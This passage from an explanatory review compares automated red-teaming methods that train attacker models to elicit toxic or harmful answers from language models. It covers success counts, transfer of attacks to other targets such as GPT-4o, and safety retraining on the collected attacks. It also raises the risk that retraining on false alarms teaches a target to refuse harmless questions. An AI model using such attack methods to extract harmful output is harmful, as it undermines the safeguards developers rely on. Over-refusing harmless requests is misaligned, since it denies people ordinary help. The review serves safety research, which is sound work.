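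Hong and colleagues count the different prompts whose answers scored above 90% for toxicity on two further targets, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, where each method wrote 120,000 prompts. CRT found about 50,000. On GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, four runs of the success-only attacker found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395. Two of those runs had a high success rate with little diversity, and the other two had high diversity with hardly any success. The four runs would look very different if judged only by success rate and diversity, but the counts show that all of them found far fewer attacks than CRT.

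These counts treat any two non-identical prompts as different, so changing one word in a successful prompt can count as a new success. Counting only prompts that differ in meaning would give lower numbers, which would depend on the researchers' cut-off for similarity. A count is therefore useful only if the study also states its rule for duplicates and how many prompts the attacker wrote.

### Attacks on other targets

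An attack that works only because of a quirk in one target or in the judge's response to it is unlikely to work elsewhere. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, drew 1,024 prompts from each, and tried them on ten other language models, all small or old by 2026 standards, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Starling families.

| Attacker | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | Targets with any success |
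|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 7.71% | 27.31% | 10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.16% | 6.26% | 10 |
| REINFORCE | 0.00% | 90.81% | 1 |
| PPO + Novelty | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 |
| GFlowNet | 4.48% | 43.64% | 10 |
| GFlowNet + MLE | 22.94% | 77.16% | 10 |

REINFORCE repeated a single prompt, which worked about 91% of the time on Mistral-7b-instruct and failed on the other nine targets. With only one attack, transfer to a target depends entirely on whether that prompt works there, so the average over the ten targets, about 9%, doesn't represent the result on any of them.

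PPO + Novelty had no successes in these tests, even on targets that its starting attacker could break. That starting attacker is the one in the supervised fine-tuning row, and an unchanged copy of it would have had about 177 successes. The result adds to the evidence that training removed successes the attacker already had, and it fits a drift towards harmless prompts.

GFlowNet + MLE transferred best to every target except Mistral-7b-instruct. Its attacks still succeeded less often on all ten other targets than on Gemma, the model it trained against, so some of them must have been specific to Gemma. Few-shot prompting, which involves no training against Gemma, did better on five of the ten other targets than on Gemma.

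A varied collection of prompts also gives a tester more to choose from when the target changes. Lee and colleagues took the prompts they had stored from attacking Gemma, rescored them on a new target, and trained a new attacker on the ones that worked. The new attacker succeeded more often than the original one did unchanged, and training it didn't require repeating the compute-intensive first stage.

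Prompts from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o, slightly more often than on the original target. GPT-4o may have refused less often. If the judge was again Llama-Guard, which reads the prompt together with the answer, harmful-sounding prompts may also have influenced its verdicts. Testing on a different target checks whether an attack depends on one model's weaknesses, but if the judge stays the same, its mistakes can affect both results.

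### Retraining the target on the attacks

Developers use attacks as training data, so the most direct test of a collection of attacks is to train the target model to refuse them and see whether it becomes safer. Training on repeats of one attack should fix little more than that attack, and training on varied prompts that never worked should fix almost nothing. The test doesn't require a diversity score, because a collection only does well if it covers many real faults.

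Lee and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts from each of their six attackers. They had Gemma-2b-it write a refusal to every prompt, trained a separate copy of Gemma on each attacker's set, and attacked each copy with prompts from all six attackers. Llama-Guard judged the answers. The first column below shows an estimate of how many of the training prompts had worked on the original Gemma.

| Source of the training prompts | Working attacks, approximate | Success of few-shot attacks | Success of GFlowNet + MLE attacks |
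|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | 18.31% | 85.16% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40 | 18.50% | 92.27% |
| Few-shot prompting | 187 | 15.18% | 82.50% |
| REINFORCE | 1,008 near-copies | 17.21% | 81.07% |
| GFlowNet | 118 | 17.68% | 88.07% |
| GFlowNet + MLE | 872 | 1.68% | 3.75% |

Only the prompts from GFlowNet + MLE gave much protection. The fall to 3.75% was measured on partly familiar material, since the same attacker produced both the test attacks and the training data. The fall from 18.31% to 1.68% is better evidence of general protection because the few-shot attacks came from a separate source. REINFORCE supplied more working prompts than GFlowNet + MLE, but they were nearly identical and barely helped.

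The comparison with the remaining attackers is less clear. Lee and colleagues did not remove failed prompts from the training sets, so GFlowNet + MLE supplied over seven times as many working attacks as plain GFlowNet. Its advantage could come from the number of working attacks, their variety or both.

The table omits the copy trained on PPO + Novelty's prompts because its results are hard to interpret. If two figures that seem to have been swapped are switched back, its rates for few-shot, GFlowNet and GFlowNet + MLE attacks match those of the original Gemma to two decimal places. This could mean that the training had no effect, or that the figures were copied from the original model. But REINFORCE's repeated prompt never worked on this copy, although it worked 98% of the time on the original. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how useful a novelty-dominated collection of prompts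 is for safety training.

*DiveR-CT* comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. It took attacks from the success-only attacker, from CRT with a success weight of 0.4, and from the constrained attacker with a threshold of 0.7. The last two had similar success rates before filtering. It kept only prompts whose answers the judge had scored above 0.5, paired each with one of 50 refusals written by GPT-4 Turbo, and mixed them with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Every mixture had one attack for every two ordinary instructions, so each method supplied the same proportion of supposedly successful attacks. *DiveR-CT* then trained three copies of GPT2-alpaca on each method's mixture and tested them on three public collections of harmful requests, which none of the attackers had written.

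Safety training on CRT's attacks made the target safer than training on the success-only attacker's, and training on the constrained attacker's attacks made it safer still. This is good evidence that variety among successful attacks is useful, and that CRT's novelty rewards can provide some of that variety on an easy target. It does not show whether the same would hold on a robust target, where CRT finds fewer successes and more of them may be false.

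False alarms can also damage the retrained target. CRT's published successes against GPT2-alpaca include a question about whether cows are unethical, which drew a foolish answer with a toxicity score of 73%. If that question entered the training data, the target learned to refuse it. Enough such examples could teach the target to refuse harmless questions, which would look like an improvement on a test made up only of harmful requests. In both studies, retraining hardly changed scores on standard tests of general ability. But those tests consist largely of multiple-choice questions, so a target could do well on them and still refuse ordinary requests.

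In Lee and colleagues' experiment, Llama-Guard both rewarded the attackers and judged the retrained targets, so the final test repeats any mistakes it made during training. Suppose it flags 100 attacks, of which 60 are real and 40 are false alarms. If the retrained target refuses them all, the test will count 100 faults as fixed when there were only 60. If Llama-Guard instead classifies a certain kind of harmful answer as safe, the attackers will get no reward for finding it, the training data will contain few examples of it, and the final test will not count it as a failure. To detect these problems, people or a judge not used in training would have to grade the retrained target's answers to both harmful and harmless prompts.
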